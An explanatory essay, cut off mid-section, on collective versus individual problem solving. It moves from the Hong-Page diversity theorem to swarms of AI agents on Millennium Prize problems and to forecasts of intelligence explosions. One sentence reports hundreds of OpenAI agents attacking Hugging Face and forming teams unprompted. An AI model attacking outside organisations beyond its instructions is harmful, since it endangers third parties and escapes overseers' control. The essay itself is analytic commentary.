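If similar people add little to each other, a varied group might do better than a group of the most able individuals. Hong and Page tested this with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their solvers look for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward whenever one of them leads to a higher number. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same place, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher number.

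With steps of up to 12, ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average of 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for the ten who did best alone. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. But the random group was only slightly less able, as well as more varied. In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Its main assumptions are that:

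- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver always finds the best solution;
- from any solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Suppose we draw solvers at random, allowing repeats. By the theorem, for some group size, a random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the top performers from a larger draw.

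*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that satisfies the assumptions. There are four possible solutions, and the table shows where each solver ends up when it starts from each one.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
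| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver A is the best alone, with an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with 0.69 for B and for C. Two copies of A still average 0.75, because they both get stuck at b. A and B together always reach d, since B can get from b to c and A can get from c to d. B and C average 0.81, so they beat two copies of A, though neither is the best solver alone. But A and C average only 0.75, because C, though different from A, also gets stuck at b.

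The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so it always finds the best solution, while the top performers from a large enough draw are all copies of one solver, who sometimes fails. Her example has only six different solvers, a random group of fifty, and fifty top performers chosen from a draw of 10,000. Real job applicants are not identical, so an employer could not hire a group like the fifty top performers. She also noticed that the proof needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have the same value.

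Thompson attributes the simulation's result to randomness instead of diversity. Groups she chose for having the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the median random group. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and argues that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but thinks her point about randomness is valuable.

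Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, and nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But the best solvers for one set of random numbers had no advantage on another set, so their success was due more to luck than to expertise. The researchers then added the missing condition by making neighbouring numbers similar, which allowed skill at one problem to carry over to others of the same kind. With this change, groups of experts usually beat the more diverse groups.

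*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when. That seems right for human teams. Thompson's objection about copies is a good reason not to use the theorem for hiring people. AI developers, however, can run fifty copies of their best model. If the copies all get stuck in the same place, a weaker model that gets stuck somewhere else may be worth more than the fiftieth copy. Real copies vary somewhat in their answers, so the problem is smaller than the theorem implies.

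### Kasparov and the Polymath project

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

Amateurs voting without advice would probably have lost much sooner, because a single mistake can lose a chess game. A player who avoids a serious error on 99 per cent of moves has only a 54 per cent chance of getting through 62 moves without one. But the organisers had appointed four young players to suggest moves, and for much of the game the voters followed one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, who drew on analysis that other people posted online. Strong players could look for good moves and check each other's ideas, so the team was closer to the best-member rule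 than to Condorcet's jury. It evidently played far better than its average member, though one game isn't enough to tell exactly how strong it was.

The Polymath project began in 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work on a problem together by posting even very small ideas. He wanted a more elementary proof of a known theorem about a game like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If there are enough dimensions, anyone who fills even a small fixed share of the squares must complete a line. Over about six weeks, 27 people wrote some 800 comments and found the main ideas of a proof. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medalists, so the project didn't really test whether ordinary people can replace exceptional ones. It showed that able people can combine partial ideas quickly when others can check them.

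A later Polymath project gives a better comparison. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. A Polymath group reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a different method, which Tao found independently at about the same time. The group then worked with Maynard to reduce it to 246. Individuals found both new approaches, and the group was extremely good at improving them. This is only one problem, and two people found the second method, so it doesn't show that Zhang or Maynard was irreplaceable.

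### Do groups beat their best members?

Experiments allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give the same task to groups and to people working alone. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,200 people to assign imaginary students to rooms while following rules about who could live near whom. They made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules, and measured efficiency as the score divided by the time taken. Interacting groups were more efficient than even the most efficient of the same number of people working separately, but only on the harder versions. The groups also found better solutions than most individuals, though not than the highest scorers.

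*The Task Space* describes a larger experiment with 20 tasks and 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had worked alone. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than the best individual in only five. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better, depending on the task and its difficulty.

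Groups again gained more over the average individual as the room-assignment task became harder. But in a game of Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they appear, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game became harder. Complexity probably helps groups when members can search different parts of a problem, and hurts them when they have to coordinate quick reactions. These were mostly short tasks for small online groups, so the results may not apply to a laboratory whose members have worked together for years.

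The comparison with the best individual may also be too demanding in practice. The researchers identified the best person after seeing everyone's results, which an employer usually can't do. If nobody knows in advance who will do best, a group that reliably beats the average person may still be a good choice.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter.

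For separate tasks that people can already do, such as translating a thousand documents, a thousand copies of a mind are worth about as much as one copy that works a thousand times faster. A cleverer mind that works at human speed helps little with these tasks unless it finds a way to automate them. A fast mind can also speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the last, which adding more people can't do. However, a thousand estimates by one fast mind probably share more of their errors than estimates by a thousand different people, so speed is a poor substitute for independent judgement.

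Faster minds or more minds can substitute for a better one if an ordinary mind has a reasonable chance of success, its attempts differ, and someone can recognise a right answer. It may take hundreds of ordinary attempts, or hundreds of thousands, to match one by a better mind, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources each attempt takes. When the chance of success is close to zero, or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, only a better mind will help directly.

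But the chance of success can change as people learn. No number of mathematicians in 1640 could have found Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a year, because it uses areas of mathematics that did not yet exist. Their successors created those areas over the next three and a half centuries, and one person could then find the proof. Bostrom similarly argues that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. This makes them equivalent only in the very long run, and a group that needs a century to do what a better mind could do in a year is a poor substitute.

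## What happens when many copies of an AI model work together?

Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. A developer can add another copy within seconds, without recruiting or teaching anyone, and copies read and write messages far faster than people do.

Copies soon start to differ in use because each one works from its own context, the text available to it, which includes its instructions, messages from other copies and the results of its work so far. Copies with different jobs quickly learn different things, so they still have to send each other messages to share what they find.

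### Many separate attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and let them work separately. Bradley Brown and colleagues did this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), collecting up to 10,000 answers from one model to the same question. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one fix worked for 56 per cent of the bugs.

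Software comes with tests, so a computer can pick out the fix that works. The researchers also tried mathematics problems where a model had to choose its final answer without a test. Given 10,000 attempts at each problem, a small Llama model found the right answer at least once for over 95 per cent of them. But its most common answer was right for only about 40 per cent of the problems, hardly better than after 100 attempts. These are old, weak models, but the result is what we would expect from the best-member rule and the arithmetic of shared mistakes.

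Mixing models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, they would agree 33 per cent of the time by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

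Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. In research, this similarity could matter more than shared errors, because a group looking for a new approach needs members who start with different ideas.

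### Dividing the work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies do better when they cooperate. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total budget.

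| Task | One agent compared with the best group | One agent compared with the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Group 81% better | Group 57% better |
| Searching the web | Group 9% better | Group 35% worse |
| Office tasks | Group 6% better | Group 11% worse |
| Fixing software | Group 2% worse | Group 15% worse |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | Group 39% worse | Group 70% worse |

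On a sixth task, a mixture of command-line jobs, the separate agents did 2 per cent better than one agent, while the group with a coordinator did 19 per cent worse.

The financial task suited a group because several agents could search different sources at once. In *Minecraft*, one agent can craft an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The groups assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

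Groups also tended to be less useful where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, but not always. A single agent succeeded at 63 per cent of the office tasks, and a group that debated still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains 37 per cent of the variation in results. It works better for choosing between arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one in 87 per cent of cases not used to fit it.

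The equal budget makes this a fair test of organisation, but it left each member of a group with fewer steps. Companies usually add copies so that they can use more computation. In 2025 Anthropic's Research system, in which one copy of Claude directs several others, beat a single copy by 90 per cent on the company's own test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Epoch AI argues for groups on the grounds that a single agent can't make good use of so many tokens, because models become less reliable when their context grows very long.

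Communication also becomes a burden as a group grows. If ten agents each send one message to all the others, the group has 90 messages to read, and a hundred agents have 9,900. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the number of tokens grows with the square of the group's size, while performance first rises and then falls. On logic and abstract algebra, one Llama model's accuracy dropped by 27 per cent as the group grew from one agent to eight.

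These experiments probably understate what newer models can do together. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, says that developers had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to send messages. In July 2026, when hundreds of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, they formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to.

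### Can one copy supply its own debate?

A single model may already get some of the benefits of a group. James Evans, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and three colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 work partly by imitating a conversation. The reasoning these models write out contains questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements much more often than the output of ordinary models.

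To test whether this style improves reasoning, the researchers identified a pattern of activity in a small version of R1 that is associated with surprise in conversation. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the model's accuracy on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target rose from about 27 to about 55 per cent. In a separate experiment, small models trained first on written dialogues improved faster during later training than those trained first on monologues.

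This is fairly good evidence that a conversational style helps a model reason, at least on puzzles like these, but it isn't evidence about real groups. The supposed speakers share one set of weights and one context, so they never have to inform each other, and they can't work at the same time. Strengthening the pattern may also have helped simply by making the model check its work more often. If a single copy can argue with itself, that is a reason to expect less benefit from adding a second copy.

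### Harder problems or faster answers?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that although large groups of agents can finish many problems sooner, they do little to help a model solve harder problems.

The benefit of adding agents depends on how steeply the returns diminish. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks returns on hard problems diminish even faster, with each tenfold increase in agents bringing the same small gain as the last, or a smaller one. He contrasts this with forecasts in which doubling the number of AI researchers at least doubles their output.

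Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his view. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, a group of 100 was far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up with more time. Toby Ord estimates that the parallel exponent λ for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is about what economists find for people. With an exponent in that range, a hundred times as many agents would work roughly 10 to 25 times faster.

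Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported a different result in September. Their groups of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents with plenty of time and resources, and a group completed one task that no single agent did. The advantage was largest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. It's unclear how many other tasks share these features.

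Some of the flattening Naam describes may come from the tests. On a fixed set of problems, the first few agents solve the easy ones, and the score can't exceed 100 per cent. Even perfectly independent agents would therefore produce a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. A flat curve doesn't show that the thousandth agent would be useless on a problem nobody has solved. Naam says that the data are thin and that he expects to revise his conclusion. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, is unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

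### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the most prominent case of many copies of a model working on a single hard problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called a blowup. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

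OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, using a model it had been training since 28 August. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, Clay accepts either a proof that smooth flow always lasts or an example of a blowup, and OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to different groups.

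OpenAI also set some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can produce a blowup with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents found such a blowup in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

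On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or around 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If every agent had read every message, there would have been 27 billion readings in total, so most messages must have reached only some of the agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the attempted problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of Astra, which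 makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

OpenAI says its system produced the proof, but people made several of the important decisions. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved the agents and decided when groups should share ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair.

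### Was it the model or the number of copies?

This run combined the new model with a huge group of agents, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributed. OpenAI also changed the model partway through. Brown said on a podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried it because such runs are expensive. He gave the use of many agents less than 10 per cent of the credit and attributed the rest mainly to the model.

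Brown specialises in groups of agents, so he has little reason to understate their contribution. But dividing the credit by percentage may not mean much when two things are both needed. In a made-up example, an agent running the old model has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, and an agent running the new model has a one in 10,000 chance. The table shows the chance that at least one agent succeeds, assuming their attempts are independent.

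| Model | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.0001% | 1% |
| New | 0.01% | 63% |

With 10,000 agents, changing the model raises the chance from 1 to 63 per cent. With the new model, adding agents raises it from 0.01 to 63 per cent. Each change, considered alone, seems to account for nearly all of the result. To measure their real effects, OpenAI would have to run the new model in small groups and an older model in large ones, preferably several times each.

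The Euler result is the closest example of a smaller run. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000. So a fairly small group could solve a serious open problem with this model, but that problem was different from the larger group's, and the larger group had the smaller group's solution to build on.

Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that a single copy would have found the proof eventually. Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how long that might take. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times faster than one, so 88 hours of their work would take one agent about a year. If λ is 0.7, it would take about six years. These figures come from a different model and may not apply to such a large group. They also assume one agent could keep track of years of its own work, which no current model has shown it can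 do.

### The rumour and the rival team

OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic and collaborated with him in his spare time. The rumour was wrong. The pair had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to find a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the Euler equations are a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge got their basic idea from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with rougher forces.

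Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results on 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster said OpenAI had offered to let him write the paper on Navier–Stokes, but without Alpöge as a coauthor. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and it accepts that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

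Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had drawn on the drafts he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, but at first couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system at all (reported in Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*), but no outsider has confirmed this.

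Even if OpenAI is right, the two efforts weren't fully independent. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem is a strong reason to try it, even if the rumour is false. Both teams also used the same broad approach, although OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close to solving Navier–Stokes, the 10,000 agents might have brought the solution forward by only a few months.

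In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean code for the proof does not match its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the result is probably correct. But people who study the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

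Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review. It considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and is generally accepted. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so other mathematicians could not fully verify the result.

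### Ten Balabans

OpenAI announced another result on 26 October, on the Yang–Mills problem. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a "mass gap", which implies that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said its model had proved existence. A committee of five outside physicists agreed on 10 November, after checking that roughly a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. The mass gap remains open.

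The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," he said.

Witten's claim is about extra copies of a rare mind, and he didn't say that a thousand ordinary mathematicians would have been enough. The heroic theory would explain why there was only one Balaban, and the remaining work would be labour that few people could do. AI developers can easily make ten copies of an able model, so AI may be especially useful on problems held up by a shortage of such people. The mass gap may not be one of them, since Witten thinks it offers no comparable starting point and is probably still far from a solution.

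Knowing whether the proof took ten copies of the model or ten thousand would be useful, but OpenAI has released few details of how the model found it. The committee has not published the 1,147-page written version of the proof, which its members don't claim to understand fully.

### One mathematician and Claude

On the same day in November as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that determines how far the number of primes below a given limit can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated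 the checks and found no errors.

Alpöge reportedly found the result by working closely with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, not by using a large organised swarm. He chose the general direction, and Claude then supplied the step he considers most surprising. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes his note, in which he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He doesn't yet understand all of the argument.

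This makes it harder to argue that the hardest problems need thousands of cooperating agents, but it doesn't show that Alpöge used only one copy. Writing 17 million lines in six weeks takes nearly five lines a second without a pause, on top of the reasoning and failed attempts. Many copies were probably running at once, even if one person was directing them. The problems, models and people also differed from those in OpenAI's run, so the two can't be compared cleanly.

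There may also be a second proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be a multiple discovery, made once with AI and once without, and Claude will have brought the result forward by only a few months. If it has a serious gap, nobody knows how long people would have needed without AI.

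All three results came from mathematics, where Lean can verify a proof even when nobody can read it. Large groups can tolerate many failures if a computer discards them automatically. But the check that Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes is a check of logic. It can't show why the result is true or which parts of the proof will be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians still have to extract the ideas from 17 million lines, and that work may be much harder to divide.

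### Broad work

Large groups have a simpler advantage when a job consists of thousands of separate questions. OpenAI worked with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from millions of mouse brain cells in which scientists had disrupted different genes. Thousands of agents running GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, each took one genetic change, examined its effects and searched the literature for an explanation. The agents finished in 32 minutes, and the team estimates that people working through the changes one at a time would need months or even a year.

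Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* says the researchers also gave the whole job to a single agent. On the largest workload, that agent cited 11 references, while the group cited more than 700. Experts who didn't know which system wrote each report preferred the group's reports 75 per cent of the time.

This is close to adding up the work of all the members, so the group's win isn't surprising. One agent trying to discuss thousands of genes in a single context has to leave nearly everything out. A fairer comparison would be with one agent that handled the genes one at a time, with a fresh context for each. It might produce equally good reports, but much more slowly.

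The number of references also measures how broad the work is, not whether its conclusions are true. The agents linked the gene DCTN1 to cholesterol production, which may be a clue to a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. They also noticed that two genes that normally work together had different effects in some neurons. Scientists have not yet tested these ideas in the laboratory.

The Russian report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* describes a more open-ended experiment, in which nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories worked on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, from August to November 2026. The agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They averaged roughly ten messages each, compared with 270 in the Navier–Stokes run, so they were much more like a scattered profession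 than a single team. They reviewed each other's papers, reran the experiments and publicly withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. They marked each one out of ten.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
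|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents lead by a wide margin in rigour, plausibly because an agent can rerun somebody else's code, which takes more effort than most human reviewers would accept. They trail in novelty by much less. But AI judges may share the agents' tastes, and they may be better at spotting a missing control than at telling whether an idea matters. The people who ran the project noticed that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, as the studies of similar answers would suggest.

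People still set the general directions and budgets. They also had to go through the papers afterwards to decide which deserved attention, and this work grows with every agent added.

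## Which routes to transformative AI do these views predict?

Most people who expect transformative AI think machines will do a growing share of scientific research, starting with research on AI itself. They disagree about whether one exceptional system, many copies of one model or many different systems will do the decisive work.

### One system pulls far ahead

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated Good's intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to go from unimpressive to far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours, a jump he called "foom".

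He thought this was possible because an AI could use its intelligence to become more intelligent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that he defined an intelligence explosion as accelerating returns from thought invested in improving thought. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction depends on how many neutrons from each split atom, on average, split another atom. If the number is even slightly below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised it to about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Similarly, an AI project might have little to show for years, then make one small improvement that takes it past the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

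Hanson replied that the world economy had sped up greatly before, with farming and then with industry, and that neither change had let one small group outgrow everybody else. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and skills, which no single team could build faster than the rest of the world combined. He therefore expected projects that traded improvements to beat a project that worked alone. Yudkowsky doubted that they could trade much, because a part from one AI might be useless in another with a different design.

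Modern AI partly supports both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Language models get most of their knowledge from people's writing, and companies usually match each other's advances within months, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But the models owe much of their success to a fairly simple and general design, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a version of Yudkowsky's forecast in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He accepts that language models are improving gradually at many companies, but expects superintelligence to come instead from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He argues that a fairly simple, general method of learning must be possible, because people can learn chemistry and aircraft design with brains that evolved before either field existed.

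Byrnes thinks that between zero and thirty person-years of further research could take such a system from looking irrelevant to being far more capable than people. Language models are useful early because they imitate what people have already worked out, but a system that has to work things out for itself may be useless until it can work out nearly anything. A small team with modest computers could then reach that level before anyone else noticed.

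This forecast is hard to test because it predicts that we will see nothing unusual until very late. The human brain shows that a powerful general learner can exist, but not that only a few steps separate a weak one from a strong one. Backpropagation needed about twenty-five years of improvements in data and computers before it beat rival methods at most tasks. Those computers now exist, so a new method could spread much faster, but rivals have them too. It is unclear whether a few months' lead would be enough to keep the first team ahead.

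### Many copies do the research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects something closer to a workforce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes him describing it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This forecast shares the heroic theory's assumption that rare ability matters, but also assumes that a company can copy that ability.

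Amodei guessed that millions of geniuses might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He did not expect them to make science millions of times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments, work with poor data and get permission from people.

AI research may have fewer such delays. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These researchers would find better software, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who could then improve the software again without waiting for new chip factories.

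In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many researchers that might be. The 22 contributors include Eth and Davidson as well as senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper develops the same argument and doesn't independently support it. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

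The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power per task than today's models. It also counts only the amount of labour and assumes the models have the necessary ability. Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top human researchers might be behind the biggest innovations in AI. If so, copying one of them a million times could be enormously valuable, but only if the copies don't all miss the same ideas.

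Data could also hold the copies back, since they can invent their own training problems only where a computer can check the answers. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough for general superintelligence.

### Ability spreads across many systems

Hanson's position in 2008 is an early version of the third forecast. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed another version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people picture advanced AI as a single agent with its own long-term goals mainly because they are used to thinking about people. Companies want particular jobs done, such as translation, chip design or the training of another model. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of AI services for such jobs could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including improve itself,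 without any one system being in charge. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. An agent that can't read a scanned contract, for instance, could pay another agent to do it. They call this "patchwork AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people). Since testing each agent separately could miss what the network can do, they propose controlled markets in which agents have reputations and outsiders can audit transactions.

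Both forecasts fit the social theory and Chollet's claim that civilisation does most of the problem-solving. They also fit how people use AI today, with models doing many short jobs for many customers. But Drexler expected more specialisation than has happened so far. The leading developers sell general models, because one model trained on nearly everything has turned out better at most tasks than a collection of narrow ones. The large groups of agents that have solved famous problems were also mostly copies of one model.

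Falling costs are a stronger reason to expect ability to spread. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing needed for a given AI task gets at least four times cheaper each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now, though those companies would presumably be using something better by then.

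*From AGI to ASI* also describes routes that could be compatible, with several happening at once. Its four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, combining large numbers of agents, and having AI improve AI. It requires a superintelligence to exceed large organisations of people, so a system that only beat the best individual scientist wouldn't qualify.

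### A model of research

Economists have a standard way to estimate what more researchers would do. In its simplest form,

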